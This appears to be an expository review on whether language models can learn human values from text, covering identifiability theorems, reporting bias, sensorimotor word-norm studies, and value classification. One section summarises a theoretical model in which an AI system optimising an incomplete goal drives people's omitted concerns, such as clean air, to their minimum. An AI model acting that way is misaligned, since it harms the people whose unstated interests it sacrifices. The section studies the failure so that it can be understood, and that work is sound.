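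The method depends on writers behaving as the model assumes. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the equation to the probabilities that real language models give to sentences. On general test sets it detected entailment better than chance, but with the sign reversed, because entailed sentences were more likely than others to come next. People repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something. In samples from books, news, reviews and other sources, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the five before them. Writers who always avoided redundancy would produce such sentences only about once in 100,000. The text did contain information about entailment, but interpreting it with the assumed theory of how people write would have given the opposite of the correct result.

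### What next-token prediction fixes

Language models learn probabilities for the next token, and a series of theorems shows what those probabilities fix inside a model. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models of the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where x is the passage so far and y is a possible next token. The lists of numbers f(x) and g(y) represent the passage and the token. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. Many language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, have this form.

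Suppose models 1 and 2 make identical predictions. For any two tokens a and b, the logarithm of their probability ratio is f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)), because the sum in the denominator cancels. The models agree on this ratio, so

f₁(x)·(g₁(a) − g₁(b)) = f₂(x)·(g₂(a) − g₂(b)).

We can take as many pairs of tokens as f has entries and use the differences between their lists as the columns of two matrices, L₁ for the first model and L₂ for the second. Then L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x). If both matrices are invertible, f₂(x) = Af₁(x), where A = (L₂ᵀ)⁻¹L₁ᵀ is the same for every passage, so the two models' representations differ only by a linear map. Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that the matrices be invertible a diversity condition. It is easy to meet in practice because models have far more tokens than f has entries.

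A linear map can still combine the entries. Suppose one model represents the resident who objects to felling the wood as (3, 1), the weights on wildlife and on quiet. Another could use (4, 1), whose first entry is the sum of the two weights. If it also replaces each token's list (g₁, g₂) with (g₁, g₂ − g₁), it makes the same predictions, since 4g₁ + g₂ − g₁ = 3g₁ + g₂. So the theorem doesn't identify any entry as the weight on wildlife.

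Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, extended the result to models that fail the diversity condition or have lists of different lengths. When such models make the same predictions, their representations need to match only in the parts that affect those predictions, and the other parts can differ in any way. Some patterns, such as a straight-line relation between a passage and the answer to a question about it, then appear either in all models with the same predictions or in none. Marconato and colleagues make no assumption about what produced the text, and note that such patterns could in principle hold among meaningless strings.

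Exact agreement in predictions is a strong requirement. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can be arbitrarily close in their predictions, by the usual measure, and still have representations that no linear map connects. They also find dissimilar representations in image classifiers that perform about equally well. In their tests on synthetic data, though, wider networks had more similar representations.

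Models can agree perfectly on a representation that doesn't match what caused the text. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "statistical identifiability", where every training run produces the same representation, from "structural identifiability", where the representation matches the hidden cause of the data. A model computes its representation from the text alone, so if a resident with weights (3, 1) and another with weights (1, 3) write the same letters, every model will represent the two in the same way. A model can also discard any feature of the past that doesn't affect the next-token probabilities, as *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows.

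To get from representations to causes, researchers have to assume something about how the text arose. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts c, such as topics or moods, generate both the passage x and the next token y. Their main result is

f(x) ≈ A[log p(c | x)] + b,

where the square brackets contain one entry for each possible combination of concepts, and A and b are the same for every passage. The representation is therefore close to a linear map of how probable each combination is, given the passage. The result needs several assumptions besides diversity:

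- The concepts take a limited number of separate values, and the passage affects the next token only through them.
- The passage and next token together leave almost no doubt about which combination of concepts produced them.
- For the tokens that the proof compares, switching from one to another changes the probabilities of the concepts very little.

The assumption that little doubt remains matters most for values because it nearly assumes that text identifies its causes. This assumption fails for the two residents who write the same letters. The formula's probabilities would then describe a reader's uncertainty, and would be the same whichever resident wrote the letters. Liu and colleagues themselves mention that a speaker's intent may not show in the words.

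The map A can also lose information. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, while a model's f typically has only thousands of entries, so it may be impossible to recover all the probabilities from the representation.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves a stronger result for text produced by a hierarchy of hidden choices. Under its conditions, the text is enough to identify every concept in the hierarchy, but not to label each concept's possible values. For example, an observer could learn that writers fall into two types without knowing which type cares about wildlife. Most people could easily supply the label after reading a few letters, but they would be using their own understanding of the words.

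### What people leave out

People write about only some of what happens and what they think, so how often something appears in text depends on both how often it happens and how likely people are to report it. If an event happens 1,000 times and people report one case in 1,000, it will appear once, just like an event that happens once and always gets reported. Unless readers know something about reporting, they can infer only the product of the event's frequency and its reporting rate from the text.

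Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, repeat a well-known example from earlier research, that "people murder" is a more likely phrase in text than "people breathe". A reader who took the frequency of words for the frequency of events would wrongly conclude that people murder more often than they breathe.

Grice's maxims help to explain this. People report a murder because it is news, but they don't tell each other that people breathe, because everyone already knows. Kamath and colleagues find the same pattern in picture captions. Someone who photographs a boy throwing a ball won't add that the ball will come down, and a caption for a picture of a cat and a dog won't mention that there are no parrots. They estimate that in a collection of captioned pictures from the web, only about 0.1% of captions describe where one thing is in relation to another, while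 3.2% contain the word "black". More captions of the same kind would have the same omissions, but experiments are needed to find out whether larger models can compensate.

The same maxims suggest that people may write least about the concerns they share most widely. A resident who writes to the council to object to felling a wood will mention wildlife and road noise, which the council might overlook, but not the wish for breathable air, which nobody on the council disputes. A reader who measured concern by counting mentions could conclude that people care more about road noise than about air.

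Silence is also ambiguous, since people may leave something out because everyone cares about it or because nobody does. Both explanations fit everyday writing, but they predict different responses when the thing is threatened. After a factory fire, for example, many people write about the air, but nobody complains about how the pebbles on the beach are aligned. A corpus that covers enough emergencies can therefore reveal concerns that don't appear in everyday writing, except concerns about things that nothing has ever threatened and nobody has imagined losing.

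### What text adds to behaviour

People do imagine a great deal, however, which gives text one advantage over a record of actions. Several of the proofs about behaviour require observations of the same agent in more than one environment. A writer can describe many environments in a page, for example by saying which other jobs they would have taken and at what pay. Text can also describe attitudes to things people can't affect, such as how much rainy days lower a diarist's spirits.

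The reasons people write down help separate explanations that predict the same action. Someone who leaves a town may write that they loved the new place or that they hated the old one. Ana and Ben both eat the cake, but Ana might write that it's bad for her but worth it, while Ben might write that it's harmless. Regret helps distinguish wants from mistakes. If a person eats cake at every party and writes each time that they wish they hadn't, eating it looks more like a lapse than a change of mind.

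Fiction can set two concerns against each other in a way that rarely happens in life. A character may have to betray a friend to save a stranger, and readers argue about whether the choice was right. But writers don't necessarily share their characters' values. Fiction also has its own reporting bias, since plots usually need conflict and so underrepresent contented people who get on well.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour cannot rule out any reward function also applies to text, because writing is behaviour. The entire archive is consistent with an agent who wants nothing and writes regretful letters by reflex. Text does offer a better starting point, because the assumption that people mostly mean what they write is easier to defend than the assumption that they mostly choose what is best for them. The first assumption still fails when people flatter, misremember, or don't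 know why they acted.

Experiments on small tasks support the idea that language is good evidence about rewards. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021) let people teach a partner in whatever words they liked. Their program measured how positive each message was about the features of the task and used that to infer the teacher's rewards, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from actions. It learned successfully from new teachers. A version with added assumptions about how people choose their words performed nearly as well as human learners.

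*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) shows that a request can contain information about a person's preferences that is missing from the action it leads to. If a customer asks for the JetBlue flight, the request picks out one flight, but it also suggests that the customer likes the airline. A model that inferred preferences from the wording predicted the best choice among new flights more accurately than one that first turned the words into a booking and then inferred preferences from the booking.

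What can be inferred from text also depends on the kind of language it contains. "Take the red one" is an instruction, while "red ones are good" describes a reward and applies to cases the speaker hasn't seen. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) show that instructions work better when the listener has little freedom to act, and descriptions work better when it must act independently. In an experiment, they also recovered people's rewards with a listener that reasoned about how speakers express themselves.

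The speakers in these studies wanted a listener to understand them, and the researchers knew in advance which features could matter. Most writers in a corpus have other aims, and no one has a list of the features that could matter for human values.

### How much an omitted concern can matter

An observer might work out most of what people care about from text but miss something they never mention. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models what happens when an AI system acts on such an incomplete account. In the model, a person's utility, a number for how good a state of the world is for them, rises with each of several attributes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, raising one attribute means lowering another. The AI system pursues a goal that rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest. As it optimises this goal, it pushes the omitted attributes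 to their minimum to free resources for the others.

The theorem gives the exact condition under which optimising an incomplete goal can be ruinous. The condition concerns the states that resources would allow if the attributes had no minimum. For every level of utility, the states that reach it must form a compact set, which here means that each attribute stays within finite limits. Gains in some attributes then can't make up for ever-greater losses in another, so optimising any incomplete goal will bring utility below any chosen level, provided the minimum for an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, this outcome isn't guaranteed.

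For example, suppose a town divides 10 units of resources between quiet and clean air, and residents' utility is the natural logarithm of the amount for quiet plus the natural logarithm of the amount for air. An even split gives a utility of 3.22. A planner who has learned only about quiet will cut air to its minimum. If that minimum is 0.1, utility falls to about 0, and if it is 0.001, utility falls to −4.6. As the minimum approaches zero, utility falls without limit. If utility were the sum of the two amounts, the residents would lose nothing, because each unit taken from air would give them an equally valuable unit of quiet.

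Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can do better by revising the goal over time. Their theorem covers goals that omit an attribute entirely, so it doesn't apply when people mention an attribute only rarely, as long as the observer gives that attribute some weight. If the planner gives air a hundredth of the weight of quiet, it will spend about 0.1 units on air, and utility will be about 0. That is much worse than 3.22, but utility will fall no further however low the minimum is.

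## What learners without a body or a sense get from language

People blind from birth, the few people who have never felt physical pain, and language models, which have no bodies, all learn about experiences they haven't had, largely from other people's words. Researchers can compare their answers with those of people who have had the experiences to find out how much a learner can pick up about a concept without them.

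### Comparing answers about words

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate words. One question, for example, is how strongly they experience "flower" through smell, from 0 to 5. The average ratings are published as "norms". Researchers can ask a language model the same questions and measure how well its ratings match the norms.

The usual measure is a correlation, which is 1 if the model's ratings rise and fall exactly in step with people's, 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Pearson's version uses the ratings themselves, and Spearman's uses only their order. Neither depends on how high the ratings are overall. If people rate three words at 1, 3 and 5 for smell and a model rates them at 0, 1 and 2, the correlation is 1 even though the model rates every word too low.

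People also disagree with each other, so a model can't be expected to get a perfect score. The human ceiling is the correlation we would expect between the average ratings of two separate panels of people. Researchers who have only one panel can split it in half, correlate the two halves, and correct for the extra noise in the smaller groups' averages. If the halves correlate at r, two full panels should correlate at 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.86 between halves implies a ceiling of 0.92. A model's score of 0.7 is good if the ceiling is 0.75 but poor if it is 0.97.

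A rating for a single word also doesn't show which meaning the rater had in mind. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, had 283 students rate 112 ambiguous English words, each in four sentences. They found that earlier ratings of the same words on their own probably reflect the more common meaning, such as a wooden table rather than a table of data. So a model's rating of "table" may differ from a person's because the two ratings are for different meanings. When the sentence made the meaning clear, GPT-4's ratings matched people's reasonably well.

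### Feelings, senses and movements

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares four early models with two sets of norms, which are people's ratings of words. The Glasgow norms come from 829 people. The study used seven of the Glasgow scales, none of which is about a particular sense, including valence (how good or bad the thing is), arousal (how exciting it is) and imageability (how easy it is to picture). The Lancaster norms come from 3,500 people and cover six senses, including interoception (sensations from inside the body), and actions with five parts of the body.

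GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. The researchers gave the models almost the same instructions as the human raters. Asking the models how strongly they experienced a word through a sense or an action produced replies that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience it instead.

All four models matched people better on the seven general scales than on the senses and actions. The table shows some of the correlations for the two OpenAI models. The medians come from *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the paper.

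| Scale | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Imageability | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Actions with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the seven general scales | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the 11 senses and actions | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model's ratings resembled one person's as closely as two people's ratings resembled each other. Across four models and seven general scales, they found no evidence that the model fell short in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions, and all six involved GPT-4. The test is fairly easy, because a model that has learned from many people's writing may give something like an average answer, which tends to be closer to each person than people are to one another. On valence, all four models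 resembled individual people more than people resembled each other. Because the test is fairly easy, the text-only models' failure to pass it on any sense or action is stronger evidence that they fall short.

The evidence that models do worse on actions than on the senses is less consistent. Xu and colleagues also treated each word's ratings as a point in space and tested whether words close together for people were also close together for the model. The OpenAI models did clearly worse on actions than on the senses, but the Google models did about equally badly on both.

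Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on actions. Writers may seldom describe movements in detail, or understanding movements may depend on having a body. More detailed writing would help only in the first case. People also agree less about actions than about the senses. In Trott and Bergen's study, each student's ratings correlated with the other students' ratings at about 0.64 on average for the senses, but only about 0.47 for actions. This disagreement could lower a model's correlation with the norms for actions, but it doesn't explain why models fell short in the comparisons with individual people, which already allow for it.

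Training on images seemed to help. The more closely a scale was related to sight in people's ratings, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. A scale's link to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains and about 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM. But the newer models may have differed from the older ones in many other ways, and their developers disclosed little about the training. Xu and colleagues call this analysis a pilot.

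Published norms may also be among the texts that a model trains on. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) lists this, along with training on images, as a reason to be careful with tests of large language models. Memorising the norms would raise a model's scores, so it can't explain the low ones. GPT-3.5's score of 0.26 for imageability suggests that it hadn't memorised that part of the Glasgow norms.

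### Adding a few human answers

A model may give poor ratings because it lacks the information or because it can't turn what it has learned into a number from 0 to 5. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. Before this training, its ratings for sight correlated with people's at −0.08. Afterwards, the correlation was above 0.8 for 7 of the 11 senses and actions. The similarity between how it grouped words and how people grouped them rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

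The training examples didn't include ratings for the test words, so the model must already have had much of the relevant information about them. The human ratings taught it how to use that information on the scale. Results from a version trained only on sensory ratings of Dutch words support this. The similarity between its ratings and people's rose to 0.58 on English words, and from 0.11 to 0.35 on actions, which the Dutch ratings didn't cover.

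These gains depended on the form of the training, since multiple-choice questions about perception barely improved the model's ratings. Taste improved less than most other dimensions, from 0.36 to 0.56, perhaps because people rate most words close to 0 for taste, which leaves little variation to learn from. GPT-4o-mini accepts images as well as text, so some of the information it already had may have come from pictures. Even so, the experiment suggests that a learner's first answers can understate what it has learned, and that training on people's ratings of a couple of thousand words can bring out much more.

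### Listing properties and rating them

Abstract words such as "justice", which refer to things nobody can see or touch, matter more for values than words like "table". In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 language models on abstract words by asking them to give free associations and to rate words on scales.

In the first experiment, the models listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, following instructions from an earlier study of people. The instructions gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example for "sympathy". Another language model then sorted the answers into four categories: things people sense or do (such as a hug), social answers (friends), inner states or emotions (joy), and verbal associations (the sun). Chlapanis and colleagues calculated the share of each noun's answers in each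 category. For each category, they correlated each model's shares with people's across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations.

The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.38, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.26. Inner states and emotions made up 32.5% of people's answers, but only 8% to 14% of these last three models' answers. Verbal associations made up 26% of people's answers and 45% to 48% of these models' answers. The models mentioned sensory details and actions about as often as people did, but often for different nouns. Their answers were also much more similar to one another's than to people's.

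In a second experiment, which used 235 other abstract words, the task was to give five clues that would help a partner guess each word. The best model scored 0.37, against a ceiling of 0.92.

Chlapanis and colleagues checked whether the set-up of the first experiment could explain the low scores. Using human coders instead of a language model changed the scores by only about 0.01 on average. The best score among three leading models rose to 0.35 when the researchers asked for twelve answers instead of four, and to 0.34 when they asked for the first things an ordinary person would think of. Asking the models to recall moments when they had personally experienced the thing lowered all three scores. Because the human lists for each noun came from ten people, the researchers also pooled the answers of all 21 models, but these scored only 0.39.

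Some of the gap seems to come from training done after a model has learned to predict text. Chlapanis and colleagues tested two models before and after this later training, giving them three worked examples each time. Qwen3 8B's score fell from 0.45 to 0.36, and Gemma 3 4B's fell from 0.41 to 0.37. Both models mentioned more inner states before the later training, though still fewer than people did. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the worked examples influenced the models more before the later training. But it suggests that a finished chatbot's answers understate how close a model can come to people after learning only to predict text.

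In the rating experiment, the models rated how strongly each of 751 nouns related to 14 categories, such as colour, human emotion or morality, on a scale from 1 to 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. Some of the nouns were concrete, which might have made the task easier, so Chlapanis and colleagues also compared the rating and property-listing tasks on the 93 nouns and three categories that both tasks used. On average, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling when they rated the nouns and 32% when they listed properties.

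The table shows results for models of different sizes from the same families. The number in each name is the model's approximate size, in billions of adjustable numbers. "Inner" is the average of the ratings for emotion, morality, thought and polarity (whether something is positive or negative).

| Model | Listing | Rating, all 14 | Rating, senses | Rating, inner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.59 |
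| Gemma 3 12B | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.34 | −0.16 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Larger models usually gave better ratings, mainly because they did much better on the senses. Even the small models were fairly good at rating inner states. Larger models weren't consistently better at listing, and the largest Gemma and GPT-OSS models did worse than the smaller ones. Ratings of movement didn't improve consistently with size either. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12 on movement, but that category had only one question, so it is a weaker test than the others.

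Chlapanis and colleagues compared text-only Qwen3 models with versions of the same size that also accept images. The image versions scored lower on both listing and rating. On listing, the gap was 0.02 for the 4B pair and 0.10 for the 8B pair. For the senses, the text-only 8B model scored 0.81 and its image counterpart scored 0.30. The versions may differ in other ways, so these results don't establish that images do harm, but the text-only model's score shows that a model can learn from text alone to rate colour, touch and taste much as people do. This weakens Xu and colleagues' suggestion that a considerable amount of sensory input is essential, at least for ratings of single words.

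Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside two Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate components called features. For most of the 14 scales, they found a feature whose activity correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, including for some senses that the models themselves rated badly. When they strengthened a feature linked to inner states, the share of inner states in one model's lists rose by 9.4 percentage points. They treat these results as exploratory because both models belong to the same family.

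The low listing scores therefore don't show that text lacks information about feelings. The models seem to have learned much of this information, but when they answer freely they don't use it as people do. Some of the gap may also have little to do with missing experience. In the second experiment, the models did better on concrete words, such as everyday objects, and Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. But the best score for concrete words was 0.53, still far below the ceiling of 0.92.

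This matters for anyone who uses a language model to learn what people care about. If we ask a model what is at stake in a decision, its answer might include fewer feelings than people's answers would, even though its ratings of those feelings would be similar to people's if we asked about them directly.

### Colour without sight

The philosopher John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Colour is a good test of what language can teach. Blind people can learn an object's shape or size by touch, but they can't touch, smell or taste its colour. *Consensus Paper* (2023) points out that they can learn about colour only through communication.

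Many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. Chlapanis and colleagues mention that in 2021 Abdou and colleagues recovered parts of the structure of colour perception from language models trained only on text. A reader who has never seen red or orange could learn some of this structure from phrases such as "a reddish orange".

Someone could memorise that blueberries are blue without understanding anything else about colour, so researchers also ask about objects that nobody has described before. In *Why blueberries are blue*, Kim and Bedny asked 20 people blind from birth and 15 sighted people to choose between two colour names for each of several such objects. In related experiments that Barratt summarises for the British Psychological Society, blind people used the kind of object a new object was to draw conclusions about its colour, much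 as sighted people did. The researchers think that blind and sighted people who grow up in the same culture develop similar intuitive theories of colour, and Barratt thinks language is almost certainly the source.

Blind people's knowledge of appearance still has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately. But when asked to sort fruits and vegetables into groups, the blind participants didn't use colour.

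Blind people often knew a fruit's colour when asked but didn't use it when they could sort the fruit as they liked, which resembles the difference between rating and listing in language models. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) found a similar pattern when blind and sighted people listed features of things. The two groups shared a lot of knowledge, but blind people mentioned fewer perceptual features of animals. A learner who knows something only from other people's words may have the information but find it less useful or less noticeable. Colour, for example, doesn't help a blind person find a lemon in a bowl.

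Differences in judgement don't always come from missing information. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people agreed least when they judged how similar birds were to each other. But sighted people also disagree with each other about animals. City dwellers tend to group them by appearance, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and ecology.

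Language may also pass on the emotional associations of colours. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* found that colour-blind people linked colours to emotions in much the same way as people with full colour vision, whether they saw patches of colour or only the names. The study suggests that these links come mainly from language and general knowledge. But red-green colour-blind people can see many colours, so a study of people blind from birth would give stronger evidence about language.

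### Judging a pain one has never felt

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, grow up without most of the physical pain that injuries cause in others. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared how patients with this condition and people without it judge other people's pain. They used three kinds of material:

- Verbal descriptions of imaginary painful situations. The patients' ratings didn't differ from those of the comparison group.
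- Facial expressions. The patients were about as likely as the comparison group to infer that someone was in pain.
- Video clips of painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted. The patients gave significantly lower and more varied pain ratings, and had weaker unpleasant emotional reactions.

Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings for the faces and the clips. The comparison group showed no such relationship, perhaps because people who have felt pain can rely on their own experience. A later brain-imaging study by Danziger's group supports this explanation. According to The Psychologist, the patients' empathy scores correlated with activity in brain regions that people use to take someone else's perspective, but the other participants' scores did not. But *Walking a fine line* notes that two regions that respond to observed pain were active in both groups.

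These results support the idea that people can learn from others how much a familiar injury hurts. A written description of an injury often includes clues, such as a scream or a broken bone, that readers can connect with what others have said about pain. The patients had more trouble when they had to work out the pain from the event itself. A language model might have the same trouble with an accident report that describes what a machine did to a worker's hand but not how the worker felt, especially if the injury was unusual.

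People who have never seen and people who can't feel pain have other experiences that may help them make sense of what they hear about colour or pain. A blind person has touched a cat, felt the warmth of a fire and heard the difference between a small dog and a large one. When people call red a warm colour, a blind listener at least knows what warmth is. Someone who can't feel pain can still see other people wince, and can be afraid, sad or uncomfortable in other ways. A text-only model has no such experience.

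Models have far more text than people do, though. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take a person 20,000 years to read as much as GPT-3 trained on. Human successes and mistakes therefore don't prove whether a model could learn the same things from text. Blind people's knowledge of colour is the closest of these cases to a test of language alone, because no other sense can detect colour. But even a blind learner already has a body and a world that the words can refer to.

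### Which missing features bear on values

Some differences between a model's concepts and a person's don't matter for values. An observer who has never held a hammer may misjudge how much people use their arms with one, but this is unlikely to cause a serious mistake about what most people value. There are exceptions, since carpenters, dancers and athletes may value certain movements for their own sake. But mistakes about pain, fear, comfort or disgust generally seem far more serious, because these feelings are often why people want or avoid something.

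The evidence is encouraging for judgements of whether something is good or bad. GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text, gave valence ratings that correlated with people's at 0.90, its best result in the table above. In the rating experiment by Chlapanis and colleagues, all 21 models scored between 0.59 and 0.79 on emotion, polarity, morality and thought combined. People write a great deal about what they like, fear and disapprove of, so it isn't surprising that models can learn this from text.

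The results are more mixed for interoception, the scale that covers sensations from inside the body, such as hunger and pain. GPT-4 was almost as similar to individual people as they were to each other, with a difference of 0.11 standard deviations. The difference was 1.84 for GPT-3.5, 3.46 for PaLM and 4.06 for Gemini. Gemini did worst even though it had trained on images, which suggests that pictures aren't enough to teach a model about these sensations. These models are old, and the later ratings by Chlapanis and colleagues covered emotions but had no separate question about bodily sensations.

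A missing sense might also matter for disgust, which often involves smell or taste. As with pain, an observer can learn from text how far people will go to avoid a familiar smell, but may have trouble judging this for a smell nobody has written about.

Feelings may also be part of what abstract value words mean. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (Friedrich, Fischer and Raab, 2025) reviews theories on which people understand concepts such as justice partly by reactivating emotions and sensations from inside the body. If so, a model that has never felt wronged lacks part of what "unjust" means to someone who has. It could still learn from text which acts people call unjust and what they would do to prevent them. Friedrich and colleagues also note that most researchers now accept a mixed view, in which people represent concepts partly through experience and partly in a more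 abstract form that doesn't depend on any sense.

To make decisions for people, an observer also has to know how bad a feeling is compared with other things, and correlations don't test this. Suppose people rate the badness of a graze, a sprain and a burn at 2, 5 and 8, while an observer rates them at 1, 2.5 and 4. The two sets of ratings correlate perfectly. But if both rate the loss of a week's holiday at 6, people would rather lose the holiday than suffer the burn, while the observer would choose the burn for them. The patients in Danziger and colleagues' study made this kind of mistake when they rated the pain in the video clips too low. To detect such mistakes in a model, researchers would have to compare the size of its ratings with people's, or ask both to choose between a pain and some other loss.

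## Values read from text, checked against people

Ratings of single words can show whether a model identifies pain as bad, but not whether a particular person's values can be worked out from their writing. Suppose a program analyses a woman's posts about her neighbourhood and identifies security as the value she cares about most. Researchers could check this by asking other people which value they see in the posts, giving the woman a questionnaire about her values, or finding out what she does, such as whether she joins a neighbourhood patrol.

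Agreement with other readers would show only that the program classifies the posts correctly. The woman may write about burglaries because there have been several in her street, or because posts about crime get the most replies, while caring more about her children's freedom to play outside. Readers would still label the posts "security", so a program could agree with all of them and be wrong about her. Agreement with her questionnaire answers would be better evidence, but people can flatter themselves in a questionnaire as easily as in a post.

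### The circle of values

Most of this research uses Schwartz's list of values, which he arranged in a circle. The table shows the ten values of the original version in order, with short definitions from *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026). In the circle, the last value, universalism, is next to the first, self-direction.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism (pleasure) |
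| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success through competence), power (status and control) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint under social norms), tradition (respect for inherited customs) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

Neighbouring values have compatible aims, and opposite values conflict. For example, people who care a lot about stimulation tend to care about self-direction too and to care less about conformity. The newer list of 19 values splits some of the ten into narrower values and keeps the circular order.

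The circle helps us judge how serious a mistake is, since confusing two neighbouring values is less serious than confusing two opposite ones. It doesn't help much in deciding which value a sentence expresses. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, adjusted a trained model's answers to make it more likely to choose neighbouring values together and less likely to choose opposite ones together. The adjusted answers fitted the circle better but matched the human labels no more often than before.

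### Agreement with human readers

In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested how well models find the 19 values in single sentences from English news articles and political manifestos. Human annotators had found no value in about half of the sentences and more than one value in only 6%.

The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the annotators' labels that the model finds). It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If annotators find humility in 10 sentences, and a model labels 20 sentences with humility, 5 of them correctly, precision is 25%, recall is 50% and F1 is 0.33. The scores below are averages over the 19 values, so rare values count as much as common ones. The two DeBERTa models were trained on about 45,000 labelled sentences. The other three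 models were given only instructions and a one-line definition of each value.

| Model | Size (billions of adjustable numbers) | Sentence alone | With the whole document | Best score with extra guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 0.2 | 0.260 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa large | 0.4 | 0.242 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.198 | 0.181 | 0.219 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 0.215 | 0.171 | 0.241 |
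| Mistral Large | 123 | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.241 |

Seeing the whole document helped the trained models and slightly hurt the others. In one article, a minister argued that the country needs immigration to sustain its living standards. A trained model labeled this sentence "benevolence: caring" when it saw nothing else, but chose the annotators' label, "security: societal", when it also had the document and some guidance about values.

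The guidance came from a small library of definitions and advice on telling similar values apart, from which the system picked two passages for each input. Adding these passages raised every model's average score by 0.013 to 0.030. They helped Gemma only if they were relevant to the sentence. For the smaller DeBERTa model, random passages from the library worked almost as well, so it seems to have benefited from seeing the definitions repeatedly during training.

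Larger models weren't reliably better, though this is a weak test of size because the three large models came from different developers. These models are also well behind the best current ones, and they were given no labelled examples. Yeste and Rosso treat the scores as a lower bound.

Scores were higher in the study by Chetvergov and colleagues, which set an easier task. They collected 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values, and asked models to pick the main value in each. Across 20 models, the first choice was right 68% of the time, and the top three choices included the right value 89% of the time. The best model, Gemma 4 26B, got 86% right.

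Two language models had supplied the reference labels, and the researchers kept only texts on which these two agreed. Two people then labelled each text independently. They agreed with each other only 62% of the time, and a single person's label matched the reference 78% of the time, less often than Gemma's did. Gemma may have matched more often because it shares habits with the models that produced the reference, so the result doesn't show that Gemma reads better than people. On the 611 texts where both people confirmed the reference label, the tested models together were still right only 71% of the time.

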